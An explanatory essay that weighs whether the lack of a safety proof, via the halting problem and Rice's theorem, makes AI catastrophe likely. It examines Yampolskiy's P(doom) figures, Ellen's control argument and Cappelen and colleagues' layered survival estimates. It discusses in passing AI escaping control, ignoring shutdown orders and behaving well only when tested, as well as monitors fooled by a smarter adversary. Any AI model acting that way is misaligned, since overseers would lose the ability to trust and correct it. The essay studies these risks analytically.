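# Does the lack of a safety proof make AI catastrophe likely?

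## What "no proof of safety" says, and what it leaves open

A safety guarantee is a proof that a system never does a specified harmful thing in any situation the proof covers. Engineers have such proofs for some programs, mostly small ones. Theorems dating back to the 1930s show that no general method can prove the safety of every safe program. Some writers on artificial intelligence conclude that catastrophe, meaning human extinction or an irreversible loss of comparable size, is likely or nearly certain. For instance, Yampolskiy (2022) argues in *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* that AI can become safer but never 100% safe, and that this is not enough when humanity's existence is at stake.

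The theorems are about what people can prove. Concluding from them that AI catastrophe is likely takes several more steps, which the theorems do not provide.

### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

Some computer programs eventually stop, while others run forever, by design or by mistake. The halting problem is the task of determining, for any program and any input, which will happen. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no procedure can do this correctly in every case.

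The usual proof starts by supposing that a programmer has written a perfect checker, which reads any program, always finishes, and correctly outputs "stops" or "runs forever". The programmer could then write a second program that gives its own code to the checker, loops forever if the checker outputs "stops", and stops if the checker outputs "runs forever". The checker is wrong either way, so a perfect checker cannot exist. Logicians call such a question undecidable, meaning that it has a yes-or-no answer in each case but no single procedure gives the right answer in every case.

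Henry Gordon Rice extended the result in his 1951 doctoral dissertation. Rice's theorem covers every property that depends only on what a program does, as long as some programs have the property and others lack it. No procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has such a property. Whether a program is safe and whether it will ever delete anything are both questions about behavior, so the theorem covers them. It doesn't cover questions about a program's text, such as whether it contains the word "delete", which anyone can check.

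*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) describes a gatekeeper who reads programs written by an AI assistant and must decide which ones may run. One action is forbidden. Any program can be put inside a larger one that runs it and then, if it stops, performs the forbidden action. The larger program is unsafe exactly when the smaller one stops. A gatekeeper who could judge the safety of every program could therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

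Franco and Gershenson (2026) extend the construction to AI agents in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*. By an agent, they mean a language model coupled to a computer that runs the programs the model writes. Their example is an agent that has the computer run a harmless program and then, if that program finishes, a dangerous one. No algorithm can predict for every such agent and every input whether the dangerous program will run.

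Real computers have limited memory, and with firm limits on memory and running time the question becomes decidable, but answering it can still take an impractical amount of computation. Pérez-Acle proves that a checker that is never wrong must, on some programs, do an amount of work that grows in proportion to the number of states the program can be in. A program with only 300 bits of memory can be in about 10<sup>90</sup> states, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Franco and Gershenson similarly conclude that for agents with finite limits, the problem is solvable in principle but intractable in general.

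All of these results are about a method that is right in every case. They don't by themselves show that catastrophe is likely. Even if no method can certify every system, someone may be able to certify a particular one. A system that nobody can certify may never fail, and a failure may not be a catastrophe.

### From "no method certifies every system" to "nobody can certify this one"

Pérez-Acle describes programs of two instructions, one that loads a number into memory and one that returns it. Such programs clearly never perform the forbidden action. There are infinitely many of them, one for each number, and a simple check of their form certifies them all. This is consistent with the theorem, which rules out a perfect checker for all programs but doesn't determine how hard any particular program is to check. Yampolskiy likewise grants that people can verify a tic-tac-toe program from its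 source code, and calls it "in every sense fully controllable, explainable and safe".

Useful guarantees exist for larger software too. Programmers have built tools that automatically prove that certain routines in Windows device drivers always finish. The theorem doesn't rule out such tools because they may output "unknown". Similarly, a verifier for extensions to an operating system's core accepts only those it can prove safe, which means it rejects some safe ones. A programmer can rewrite a rejected extension until the verifier accepts it. People who build a system with a proof in mind have this option, unlike those who must judge whatever program they are given.

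Some individual programs do resist proof. *A Relatively Small Turing Machine Whose Behavior Is Independent of Set Theory* (Yedidia and Aaronson, 2016) gives a complete example, a Turing machine (an idealized computer that follows a finite table of instructions) with 7,910 internal states. The machine presumably runs forever, but this can't be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics if those axioms are consistent. If the machine were modified to take a forbidden action only after halting, it would presumably be safe, but its safety couldn't be proved from those axioms.

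Yedidia and Aaronson showed that the first step of the argument holds for one particular machine, but this took hard work specific to that machine. Showing the same for a given AI system would take an argument about that system. It may well be that nobody will ever certify large AI models, because of their size and because it is difficult to write down exactly what they must never do. These are practical obstacles that better engineering might reduce, and a theorem about all programs has no bearing on them.

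### From "uncertified" to "it will fail"

Goldbach's conjecture, which dates from 1742, is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Nobody has proved it, and nobody has found an exception among the numbers below 4 × 10<sup>18</sup>. Pérez-Acle uses it to write a program that checks each even number and performs the forbidden action if it finds an exception. Proving this program safe would also prove the conjecture. The program passed every test that Pérez-Acle ran, the longest of which covered the even numbers up to about two million. A companion program, built on the false conjecture that every square is below one million, failed at step 1,001. If Goldbach's conjecture is true, as most mathematicians believe, the first program will never perform the forbidden action, even though nobody has proved it safe.

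Yedidia and Aaronson also designed a similar machine that stops only if the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, is false. For years nobody could prove that it would run forever. Then, on 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the hypothesis, found with the AI system Claude. *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026) reports that the proof takes up about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. The proof changed what people knew about the machine, which was always going to run forever.

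Some programs are safe because nobody can certify them. For any checker that never certifies an unsafe program, one can write a program that searches for that checker's certificate of the program's own safety and performs the forbidden action if it finds one. If the checker issued such a certificate, the program would find it and misbehave, so the checker would have certified an unsafe program. The checker therefore never issues one, and the program searches forever without doing harm. Pérez-Acle built programs of this type against four simple checkers. None of the checkers certified its program, and none of the programs performed the forbidden action in 100,000 steps.

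If a program ever performs a forbidden action, a record of its run up to that point proves that it is unsafe. Every unsafe program therefore has a proof of its unsafety, although finding it may take longer than anyone can wait. If no proof exists in either direction, the program must be safe, so undecidable cases are not hidden dangers, at least for rules of the form "never do X". *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026), which argues strongly against the possibility of verification, similarly concedes that an AI can be safe even if no proof of its safety exists within a given formal framework.

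This is little comfort in practice, because many uncertified systems are simply unsafe, and when a deployed AI is proven unsafe by its failure, the harm has already occurred. Still, the lack of a certificate does not show whether a particular system is safe. Pérez-Acle states explicitly that the theorems describe worst cases and give no probability of harm. Estimating how often ordinary systems are unsafe requires separate evidence.

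A system known to be unsafe will not necessarily fail. Suppose a system acts unsafely in one in a million situations drawn from a stated distribution, a failure rate of 0.0001%. Nobody can prove this system safe, because a sound proof would have to cover the situations in which it acts unsafely. If it meets situations drawn independently from that distribution, the chance that it fails at least once is about 0.1% over a thousand situations and about 63% over a million. Nobody can prove it safe in either case, so a forecast has to come from the failure rate, the number of situations and the way they arise.

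### From failure to catastrophe

How much harm the one-in-a-million system does depends on its job. If it keeps the calendars of a large company, its unsafe act might be to show a private appointment to the wrong colleague. At a million requests a day, it will do this about once a day. People will be embarrassed, a few may be badly hurt by what is revealed, and the company may replace the system. If it runs a laboratory that can make viruses, its unsafe act might be to release one that would kill everybody, and there would be no recovering from even one failure.

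The office assistant and laboratory versions have the same failure rate, and neither has a safety proof. They differ in what the system controls and whether anyone can step in after it goes wrong. Rice's theorem includes neither factor. Pérez-Acle notes that the forbidden operation in the proofs is "a specified event, not a model of harm".

*Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021), a survey of impossibility theorems, defines safety as avoiding any departure from a desired set of states of the world. It defines a catastrophic outcome as a state from which return to that set is impossible. By these definitions, a catastrophe is a safety failure that cannot be reversed. This notion of catastrophe is also wider than human extinction, because it depends on what the people or systems concerned want.

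A system with a proof of safety could still cause a disaster, because the proof covers only the harms that someone thought to specify. Franco and Gershenson add that agents that are provably harmless on their own can produce unsafe behavior together. A proof of safety would be valuable evidence about the risk of catastrophe, but neither having one nor lacking one settles whether catastrophe is likely.

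### Two claims, and the premises they need

In 2019 the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah observed that people who call for "proof-level guarantees" before anyone builds powerful AI could be making either of two claims. The normative claim is that building such AI without a guarantee that strong would be irresponsible, given how bad extinction is and how plausible the risk is. The empirical claim is that catastrophe is nearly inevitable if people run a powerful AI system without something like a proof that it will be beneficial. Shah rejected the empirical claim but was unsure about the normative one, because powerful AI might bring great benefits, including protection against other threats to humanity.

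The virus laboratory illustrates the difference between the empirical and normative claims. Over a thousand situations, it has a 99.9% chance of harming nobody, so the empirical claim is false in this case. Almost everyone would still call it monstrous to switch the laboratory on, since a 0.1% chance of killing eight billion people means eight million expected deaths. Someone who holds the normative claim can accept that the gaps are all open, because that claim depends on how much risk is tolerable and what the alternatives are. Defending the empirical claim requires closing all three gaps.

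Shah also sketched how someone might defend the argument. The defender would argue that powerful AI will change the world, so an outcome that is neither very good nor very bad is implausible. Human values are fragile, in the sense that a small error in capturing them can spoil the result, so very bad outcomes are far more likely than good ones. Only a proof would be strong enough evidence to rule out all the bad ones. Shah would probably have accepted this if the only way to build AI were to write down a goal and hand it to a perfect maximizer, but thought that developers had many other options. The defense depends mostly on the claim that bad outcomes are far more likely, which is not part of any theorem about programs. This claim is an added premise, meaning one from outside the impossibility result that the argument needs in order to reach a conclusion about probability. There are four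 main candidates for such a premise.

- Most cases are unsafe, so that a system for which nobody has a proof is probably a harmful one.
- Something seeks the failures out, either an adversary who picks the situations in which the system goes wrong (adversarial selection) or a powerful search for high scores on a measure that only roughly matches the real aim (optimization pressure).
- The stakes are one-shot, which means that nobody can undo the first serious failure or learn from it.
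- Risks accumulate, so that even a low hazard rate, the chance of catastrophe in a given period if none has happened before it, makes catastrophe likely over enough periods.

None of these is enough on its own to make catastrophe likely. An attacker who finds every flaw in the calendar assistant gets only private appointments, and the virus laboratory harms nobody if its one fatal situation never occurs.

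## The view that catastrophe is nearly certain without a proof

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, gives one of the highest estimates of any AI researcher for P(doom), the probability that AI destroys humanity. In the Digital Disruption interview *Roman Yampolskiy*, Geoff Nielson asked him whether he put the chance that AI causes human extinction within a hundred years at 99.99%. Yampolskiy replied, "Keep adding nines." Other prominent people who fear extinction give much lower numbers. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton has estimated 10% to 20%, and Elon Musk has gone as high as 20%.

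### The perpetual safety machine

Yampolskiy compares lasting control of a superintelligence, an AI that surpasses all humans in all domains, to a perpetual motion machine, which would run forever without any outside source of energy and is forbidden by the laws of physics. According to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*, he thinks a "perpetual safety machine" is just as impossible. To build one, people would have to create the most complex software ever with zero bugs on the first try, and it would have to stay free of bugs for a hundred years or more while it kept learning, modifying itself and dealing with malicious people. In April he told the hosts of Triggernometry (2026) that the system would have to make "zero mistakes", because any mistake could be the last.

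The analogy to perpetual motion is weaker than it looks, because conservation of energy rules out every perpetual motion machine, but no known law rules out lasting safety. For example, a program that only loads a number and returns it will be safe forever. Perpetual motion is also impossible only for a machine that gets nothing from outside. An ordinary clock can run for a century if someone winds and repairs it, and people could similarly keep monitoring and repairing an AI.

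Yampolskiy answers that people can do this for a while but not indefinitely, because the gap in intelligence between people and AI will become too large, and defenders will have to protect every point of attack while an attacker needs only one. In his controllability paper, he adds that a control mechanism would have to be at least as smart as the system it controls, so developers would already need a controlled superintelligence in order to build one.

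Put together from the paper and the interviews, his argument goes roughly like this:

1. No method can decide, for every program, whether it is safe. (Theorem)
2. Nobody will be able to guarantee the safety of the superintelligence that developers actually build. (Added premise)
3. Developers will build one, probably soon. (Added premise)
4. Without a guarantee, it will sooner or later make a serious mistake or escape human control. (Added premise)
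5. The result will be human extinction or something equally bad. (Added premise)

If all five premises are true, catastrophe will happen. For catastrophe to be 99.99% likely, it must be almost certain that the added premises are all true.

### What the proofs cover

Yampolskiy also offers proofs of his own. In one, a person orders an AI, "Disobey!" If the AI obeys, it has disobeyed, and if it disobeys, it has failed to follow the order. No AI can therefore follow every possible order. This is correct, but it applies equally to a soldier or to a calendar assistant, which could respond with an error message without harming anyone. The proof rules out perfect obedience, but it has no bearing on how often an AI will ignore orders that matter, such as an order to shut down.

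Another proof shows that no person can predict every decision of a superintelligence. Anyone who could would be able to make the same decisions and would therefore be just as intelligent, which contradicts the definition of superintelligence. But people can often predict an outcome without predicting the steps that lead to it. Yampolskiy himself said on Triggernometry that he knows a smarter system would beat him at chess, though he can't say with which moves. The proof therefore doesn't rule out predicting that a superintelligence will leave humanity alive, because that is a prediction about an outcome.

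The proof is also a problem for a pessimist, because it is hard to be 99.99% sure that a superintelligence will kill everyone if nobody can tell what it will do. Yampolskiy needs a further claim, and he makes one in his paper, that safe designs, if they exist at all, are a tiny minority of possible minds. That might justify pessimism if developers picked minds at random, but they don't.

The same issue arises with Rice's theorem, which is about arbitrary programs. Yampolskiy grants that, in theory, researchers can design an AI with the safety properties they want. He argues that in practice the first general AI will be close to arbitrary, because so few researchers work on safety. He estimates their share at about 1% from conference attendance, since a top machine learning conference may draw more than 10,000 people and a safety workshop there up to 100. If safety researchers are ten times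 as productive as the others, they have about a 9% chance of building the first general AI, which leaves a 91% chance that nobody will have designed it for safety from the ground up.

Attendance at one workshop is weak evidence of what the few companies able to build such a system will do. More importantly, an AI built by people with no interest in safety can still be far from arbitrary. Its developers want it to do what customers ask, and they change or discard versions that don't. Yampolskiy replies that this process favors models that recognize tests and behave well only during them. That is a serious worry, but no theorem establishes how often this happens or how bad the results will be.

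Even if the 91% figure is right, it is only the chance that nobody builds safety in from the start. Yampolskiy's stronger claim is that no safe design for a superintelligence exists, so it doesn't matter who builds one. His proofs support this if "safe" means perfectly controlled, but not if it means unlikely to kill everyone.

### From imperfect control to catastrophe

In his controllability paper, Yampolskiy allows that imperfect control could have acceptable results. He argues that as AI becomes more capable, it gains autonomy and people lose control, but that developers could stop at a point where they give up some capability in return for some control. He writes that such a system could be very beneficial and "present only a limited degree of risk". But he also writes that, for existential impacts, "there is no such thing as partial safety".

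The two claims seem incompatible, because if limited risk is possible, the lack of a guarantee doesn't make catastrophe nearly certain. Perhaps Yampolskiy means that the equilibrium exists only for systems well short of superintelligence, and that companies will build more capable ones. That may be a good prediction about companies, but it has nothing to do with computability.

He also distinguishes losing control from going extinct. The paper states that loss of control "doesn't necessarily mean existential risk", and gives the example of babies, who don't control their parents but are much safer with them than without them. When a host of Triggernometry suggested that humans might survive as an AI's well-kept pets, Yampolskiy agreed that this was possible and called it one of the better outcomes, but pointed out that owners sometimes neuter their pets or put them to sleep.

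Whether life as a pet counts as doom depends on the definition. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that some people who give a P(doom) mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilization or humanity's loss of control over society. A very high probability is easier to defend if permanent loss of control counts as a catastrophe. But Nielson asked about extinction, so Yampolskiy needs a reason to think an AI in charge would kill people.

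His usual reason is that AI would be indifferent to people. For example, an AI might cool the whole planet because computers run more efficiently in the cold, and everyone would freeze. He said this was a hypothetical to illustrate that AI has no built-in concern for human life. An AI with great power and no such concern would be extremely dangerous, but the impossibility of perfect control doesn't determine whether developers can train an AI to have enough concern for people.

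To demand zero bugs is to treat every bug as fatal. Fridman objected that there is a big leap from getting an AI to do something unintended to getting it to hurt billions of people. Yampolskiy replied that today's failures are small because today's systems can do only limited damage. He argued that if a system can affect all of humanity, the damage will be proportionate.

This view is right about the worst failure a system could have, but typical failures may be much smaller. A nuclear power station operator could cause a disaster, yet most of their mistakes are things like misspelled emails and missed meetings.

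Errors in ordinary software vary just as widely. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008), a paper on estimating the probability of catastrophes, describes a bug in a widely used Java search routine that nobody found for nine years because it appeared only with very large lists. It also describes leftover code that set off a cascade of failures and destroyed an Ariane 5 rocket in 1996.

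If a superintelligence makes 1,000 serious mistakes in a century, and each has an independent one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone, the total risk is about 0.1%. If the chance is instead one in a hundred, the total risk is more than 99.99%. Both systems fail the test of zero bugs by the same margin, so the test doesn't distinguish a fairly safe system from a deadly one.

Yampolskiy could respond that a superintelligence would be an adversary rather than a source of random errors, so its "mistakes" would be deliberate and much more dangerous. This seems to me a better argument than the one about bugs, but it depends on the AI's goals, and an AI could carry out a hostile plan even if its code had no bugs.

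### Self-modification and the limits of control

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders of AI safety research, was unusually direct in 2012 when he wrote that with no proofs at all "doom is guaranteed". He was replying to Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell, who had suggested building AI as a tool like Google Maps, which shows people plans and leaves the decisions to them. Yudkowsky wrote that proving an AI's changes to itself to be stable wouldn't guarantee safety, but that an AI with such a proof "might work".

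The remark is about the danger that an AI that rewrites itself many times might lose its original goals, even if the chance of an error in each rewrite is small. A proof could keep that chance close to zero. The danger is smaller if developers don't let the AI rewrite itself, or if they can check each new version before it runs. Other safety researchers have suggested that an AI with human-level reasoning would handle changes to itself sensibly, even if people hadn't prepared a proof in advance.

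Yudkowsky doesn't think safe superintelligence is impossible. Yampolskiy quotes him as saying that he would feel "very relaxed" about humanity's chances if it had 200 years to work on the problem and no penalty for failing. In 2022 Yudkowsky wrote that he was pessimistic about what people would manage in practice and in time, not about whether it was possible in principle.

He has also said that a proof of impossibility would have to show, for instance, that no AI can knowably keep its goals through many rounds of self-modification with a low total probability of failure. Rice's theorem doesn't come close to showing this, because a probability of failure can be low without being zero.

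Remmelt Ellen, who writes about AI safety, and others argue that control is impossible in principle. Ellen considers machinery that learns and no longer needs people to maintain it or make its parts. A mechanism that controls this machinery's effects on the world has to detect them, model the environment, simulate what happens next, compare the results with a standard and make corrections. Every step is incomplete. For example, sensors pick up only some of what happens, and a model built on their readings has the same gaps. Ellen concludes that most of the machinery's effects will escape control.

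Taken alone, this would show only that nobody can guarantee the risk of extinction stays below a given level. Ellen also makes the much stronger claim that the risk approaches certainty over time, and defends it with an argument from selection. The parts of the machinery vary, and those whose effects happen to help them get maintained and copied will become more common. These effects will tend to create the conditions that hardware needs, which differ from those people need. Producing silicon for chips takes temperatures above 1,400 °C, while chips run best in extreme cold. Given enough time, the machinery would make the Earth unlivable for humans.

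Unlike the theorems, this argument gives a reason why uncontrolled effects would be deadly. Its weak point is that incomplete control can be good enough. A thermostat, for example, keeps a room comfortable without tracking every air molecule. Ellen recognizes that the issue is whether more control is possible than is necessary, but doesn't estimate either amount.

Ellen also doesn't say how fast the selection would work. If it took a million years, it would have little bearing on the next hundred. Selection might also have very little variation to act on if the machinery copied its designs accurately and corrected errors in the copies. Ellen grants that, going by history, the control problem could turn out to be solvable but extremely hard.

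### Where the nines come from

Yampolskiy told Nielson that he keeps meeting people who expect doom for reasons independent of his own, and that each time he has to add another nine to the probability. Adding a nine, such as going from 99.99% to 99.999%, divides the chance of survival by ten. A new reason does this only if it would make catastrophe 90% likely even if all the earlier reasons were wrong. An independent 10% risk would only lower the chance of survival from 0.01% to 0.009%.

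The reasons also have to be sound and independent. If there are ten independent reasons, each with a 60% chance of being sound, and one sound reason is enough to make catastrophe certain, then the chance that none is sound is about 0.01%. The chance of catastrophe is then about 99.99%, which is Yampolskiy's figure.

His paper collects impossibility results from many fields, including control theory, economics and physics. But these results mostly show that some ideal is out of reach, such as a voting method that meets every reasonable requirement. Any argument from them to extinction depends on the same further step, from imperfect control to catastrophe. If there is a 5% chance that this step is wrong, and humanity survives if it is, then the probability of catastrophe can't be higher than 95%, however many theorems there are.

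Ord and colleagues offer a formula for including the possibility that an argument is flawed. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the argument is sound. Then:

P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

The first term is the probability of catastrophe if the argument is sound, multiplied by the chance that it is sound. The second is the same product for the case where the argument is flawed. In their example, a report estimates the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the report's argument is flawed, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe in that case, the overall probability is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. Ord and colleagues were mostly concerned with estimates that are too low, but they point out that the same reasoning lowers extremely high estimates.

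To apply this to Yampolskiy, suppose that catastrophe is certain if his argument is sound, and that there is a 5% chance it is flawed. The sound case then contributes 95 percentage points to the overall probability. The flawed case has to contribute 4.99 of the remaining 5 to reach 99.99%, so catastrophe would have to be 99.8% likely even if his argument is flawed. The table gives the same calculation for other levels of doubt. The last column shows the overall probability if the risk in the flawed case is 20%, the top of Hinton's range.

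| Chance that the argument is flawed | Risk needed in the flawed case to reach 99.99% | Overall probability if that risk is 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 90% | 99.92% |
| 1% | 99% | 99.2% |
| 5% | 99.8% | 96% |
| 20% | 99.95% | 84% |

Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as those in top journals. They treat this rate as a lower bound on the rate of serious flaws. Yampolskiy's argument depends on several disputed premises about a technology that doesn't exist yet, so 5% seems a low estimate of the chance that it is flawed. The formula doesn't make catastrophe unlikely, and even an 84% chance would be terrifying. Anyone who concludes that catastrophe is unlikely has to reject one of the premises with some confidence.

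Nielson asked why the figure wasn't 100%. "I could be wrong," Yampolskiy answered, since one of his proofs might contain a mistake. He added that there was a tiny chance that people would be smart enough not to build general superintelligence. The missing 0.01% has to cover both possibilities. Someone who thinks there is even a 1% chance that governments and companies will hold back for the next century, and that humanity will survive as a result, can't give a figure above 99%. Yampolskiy himself calls for a permanent ban. In September 2026, speaking to the host of The Great Simplification (2026), he called it a positive sign that leaders of the top AI companies had suggested they might be open to pausing.

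In the same interview, Yampolskiy gave a different account of his number. Asked whether he had changed his odds, he said that the figure "just represents the impossibility of building a controlled superintelligence", and that the individual nines don't correspond to properties of any model. He compared the question to asking for the odds of building a perpetual motion machine, which he would put at zero. So 99.99% expresses how sure he is that nobody can control a superintelligence. The probability of extinction also depends on whether anyone builds one and what it does once it is out of control, and he accepts that it might keep people as pets.

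## The view that small risks add up to a large one

Someone who finds Yampolskiy's 99.99% far too high can still expect AI to destroy humanity eventually. A driver runs a tiny risk of a fatal crash each day and a much larger one over forty years. Similarly, if people live alongside very powerful AI for thousands of years, even a small yearly risk could make survival unlikely. This argument adds the premise that the yearly risk will stay high enough for long enough, but it doesn't require every bug to be fatal.

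*AI Survival Stories*, a 2025 philosophy paper by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, starts from two premises: AI will become extremely powerful, and extremely powerful AI will destroy humanity. If humanity survives, at least one premise is false, so the paper lists the ways this could happen and considers how likely each one is. It looks a few thousand years ahead. Destruction here means extinction, a drastic fall in population that lasts for thousands of years, or a loss of autonomy so complete that people can no longer make meaningful choices. It doesn't include a future in which AI governs but leaves people largely free to run their own lives.

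### Four layers of protection

The paper describes four layers of safety, and humanity survives if any one of them holds:

- Technical plateau: scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research that would make AI extremely powerful.
- Alignment: extremely powerful AI exists, but its goals keep it from destroying humanity.
- Oversight: some extremely powerful AI has the goal of destroying humanity, but people reliably detect and disable it.

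Cappelen and colleagues doubt that a technical plateau will save humanity, partly because AI can help to improve AI. They add that AI could be dangerous without being superintelligent, for example if millions of AIs with roughly human abilities controlled much of the economy and many weapons. Even if skeptics are right that current methods will stall for the next few decades, the plateau would have to last for millennia to save humanity.

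A ban would also have to last that long, and each country and company would be tempted to break it. Accidents might persuade people to accept a ban, much as the Hindenburg disaster ended the development of airships. But none of the paper's examples of learning from accidents has held a technology back for a thousand years. Hiscott and Hendrycks report in *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (2026) that the heads of leading AI companies called for a slowdown in September 2026, but a slowdown is a much smaller step than a permanent ban.

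Under the paper's definition, an AI that cared only about mathematics, or one that left for outer space, would count as aligned even if it didn't love people. But an AI with almost any goal may compete with people for resources and resist their attempts to control it. Companies also have little use for an AI that leaves, so they would keep building new ones until one stayed and worked.

### Three obstacles to lasting oversight

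Oversight has to work when the other layers have failed, against AI that is extremely powerful and hostile. The paper gives three reasons, taken from an earlier paper about a rock climber, to doubt that oversight can do this for long.

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?*, imagine a climber who is certain to fall. Four feet above the ground, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk would only let her fall from higher up, so it would be wrong to give it to her. They argue that AI safety measures may have the same effect, by delaying the first serious failure until AI is powerful enough to do much more harm. An optimist could reply that safety may improve faster than danger grows. The paper's three obstacles are meant to answer this reply.

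One argument for this view, called bottlenecking, is that every safety measure depends on something fallible, such as a human supervisor, a regulator, monitoring code or an off switch, and each of these can realistically be only so reliable. However, a combination of safeguards can be more reliable than any one of them. If three checks each miss one attack in a hundred, and their failures are independent, only one attack in a million gets past all three. Much of this benefit disappears if the same trick fools all of them, which is a reasonable fear when the attacker is smarter than the people who designed the checks.

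Safety also gets harder to improve as it approaches perfection, an obstacle called the perfection barrier. A dart player who can hit the board may find it more than ten times as hard to hit a bullseye that covers a tenth of it. Causing damage doesn't require such precision. *AI Survival Stories* adds that the required standard is extremely high, because AI will keep getting more powerful and the risk has to stay low for thousands of years. For example, if the yearly risk is constant, it must be below about one in 20,000 to keep the total risk over a thousand years below 5%.

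The comparison with darts works better for large accidents than for extinction. A powerful system could easily kill many people by mistake, but killing everyone, including people in remote places, might take careful planning. The climbing paper defines a failure as an event that directly causes at least 10,000 deaths, so even if such a failure were certain, we still wouldn't know how likely extinction is.

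The remaining obstacle, equilibrium fluctuation, is a problem for people who hope to use AI to make AI safer. Even if safety is usually ahead, new abilities will sometimes appear before anyone knows how to control them. The climbing paper compares this to Superman and Lex Luthor both growing stronger. Superman may usually be ahead, but it could be disastrous if he falls behind even once. *AI Survival Stories* adds that developers won't stop when they have a safe system, because they will be tempted to give up a little control for a lot more power.

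The total risk depends on how dangerous the later periods are. If each period has a 5% chance of destroying humanity, twenty of them have a combined chance of about 64%. If the first has a 5% chance and each one after it is half as dangerous as the last, the total never reaches 10%, no matter how many periods follow.

### How yearly risks accumulate

Suppose the hazard rate is the same every year, and call it p. The chance of surviving one year is 1 − p, and the chance of surviving n years in a row is that number multiplied by itself n times. Therefore:

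P(catastrophe within n years) = 1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>

If the risk of catastrophe stays at 0.1% a year, the chance of one occurring is about 9.5% in a century, 63% in a thousand years and 95% in three thousand. Cappelen and colleagues' long horizon therefore makes a large difference. Accumulation gives much less support to Yampolskiy's figure, which was for a single century, because the annual risk would have to be about 8.8%, which is not small, to reach 99.99% in a hundred years.

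The results change completely if the hazard rises or falls. The table compares four cases.

| Yearly hazard | Total risk in 100 years | Total risk in 1,000 years | Total risk if it continues forever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% every year | 9.5% | 63% | 100% |
| 0.1%, halving every decade | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 1% in year 1, 1/2% in year 2, 1/3% in year 3, and so on | 5% | 7% | 100% |
| 0.01%, doubling every decade | 65% | Practically 100% | 100% |

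In the second case, the first ten years contribute about 1 percentage point of risk, the next ten about half a point, the next ten about a quarter of a point, and so on. The total never exceeds about 2 points, however long humanity lasts, even though the risk in every year is above zero and nobody ever has a proof of safety.

Eventual catastrophe is certain only if the sum of the yearly hazards grows without limit or some year is certain to be fatal. If the hazards in successive years are h<sub>1</sub>, h<sub>2</sub>, h<sub>3</sub> and so on, the chance of surviving every year is (1 − h<sub>1</sub>)(1 − h<sub>2</sub>)(1 − h<sub>3</sub>)… Since 1 − h is never greater than e<sup>−h</sup>, this product is at most e raised to minus the sum of the hazards, so the chance of survival falls to zero if the sum grows without limit. If the sum approaches a finite limit and no single hazard is 100%,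 some chance of survival remains forever.

Even if small hazards add up without limit, they may not matter on any human timescale. In the third case in the table, catastrophe is certain eventually, but the total risk takes about 10<sup>30</sup> years to reach 50%. The chance of catastrophe reaches 99% once the hazards add up to about 4.6, which would take about 4,600 years at 0.1% a year.

Cappelen and colleagues expect the risk to grow as AI becomes more powerful, which would make the last case in the table the most realistic. People who expect it to fall have to explain what will bring it down, such as lessons from smaller failures. Rice's theorem doesn't support either side, because it holds in all four cases.

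### What correlation changes

Cappelen and colleagues write that small risks tend to accumulate over time if they aren't perfectly correlated. This is true, but correlation can greatly reduce the total. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the methods for controlling AI are sound and the risk is zero, and a 10% chance that they have a hidden flaw, which causes catastrophe with a probability of 1% each year. The risk in the first year is 0.1%, as in the constant case above. But the total over a thousand years is only about 10%, because catastrophe can happen only if the flaw exists, in which case it is nearly certain over that time.

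In this example, each year of survival is evidence that the flaw doesn't exist, so the hazard rate falls even though nobody has improved the system. The formula with changing hazards remains correct, because each hazard is already the chance of catastrophe given survival so far. It would be wrong to calculate the risk for the first year and assume that every later year independently has the same risk.

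The combined risk from many AI systems depends on whether their failures are related. A thousand unrelated systems, each with a one-in-a-million chance of causing catastrophe this year, have a combined risk of about 0.1%. If they are copies of one model and would all fail in the same circumstances, the combined risk could be as low as one in a million.

Correlation between protective layers has the opposite effect, because catastrophe requires all of them to fail. Four independent layers that each have a 50% chance of failing will all fail 6.25% of the time. If they always fail together, the risk is 50%.

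### Estimates from 0.01% to 66%

To estimate P(doom), Cappelen and colleagues multiply the chances that the layers fail. Each chance assumes that the earlier layers have already failed:

P(doom) = P(technical plateau fails) × P(cultural plateau fails, given that) × P(alignment fails, given both) × P(oversight fails, given all three)

The table reproduces their five examples. The first four rows give the chance that each layer succeeds if the ones above it have failed.

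| | Strong optimist | Moderate optimist | Alignment fan | Cultural plateau fan | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | 90% | 50% | 10% | 5% | 10% |
| Cultural plateau | 90% | 50% | 20% | 30% | 10% |
| Alignment | 90% | 50% | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| Oversight | 90% | 50% | 40% | 10% | 10% |
| P(doom) | 0.01% | 6.25% | 21.6% | 47.9% | 65.6% |

The range is so wide because disagreements about the layers multiply. The pessimist thinks each layer is nine times as likely to fail as the strong optimist does, so across four layers their estimates of P(doom) differ by a factor of 6,561. Much smaller disagreements also grow. Someone who gives every layer a 60% chance of success gets a P(doom) of 2.6%, while someone who gives each 40% gets 13%. If they discussed only one layer, they might not notice that they disagreed.

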